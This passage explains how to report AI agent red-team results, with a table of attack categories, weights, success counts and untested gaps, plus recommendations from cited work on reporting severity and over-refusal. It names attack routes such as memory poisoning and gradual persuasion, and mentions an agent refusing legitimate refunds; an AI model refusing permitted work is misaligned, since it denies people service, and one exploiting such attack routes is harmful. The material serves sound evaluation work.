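|---|---|---|---|
| Tool misuse | 0.40 | 12 / 120 | Attacks through saved notes |
| Goal manipulation | 0.25 | 24 / 120 | Gradual persuasion over long chats |
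| Privilege abuse | 0.20 | 2 / 20 | Stolen logins |
| Memory poisoning | 0.10 | 1 / 20 | Safety rules lost when the agent shortens its context |
| Harmful content | 0.05 | 0 / 20 | Languages other than English |
| Supply chain attacks | None set | Not tested | Everything: staff review tools before installing them |
| Unexpected code execution | None set | Not applicable | Nothing: no tool runs code |

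The overall success rate is 39 out of 300, or 13%, but the weighted rate is 11.5%. A reader who disagrees with the weights can change them. The 0 out of 20 for harmful content is consistent with a true rate of up to 14%, and the report should include that upper limit. The last column shows the shop what to add to the next scan.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* recommends a longer template for each category, including what counts as one test and how similar the tests are. Feffer and colleagues would add the attackers' instructions, or a description of them if publishing the full text is too risky. Li and colleagues want benchmarks to report how severe each harm is. They also want them to report how often the agent refuses legitimate requests, because an agent that refuses every refund would pass all the refund tests.

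Even the simplest of these details are often missing. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* describes a preliminary review of nine public documents from AI developers, which found only one result reported with both the exact number of harmful outcomes and the exact number of tests.
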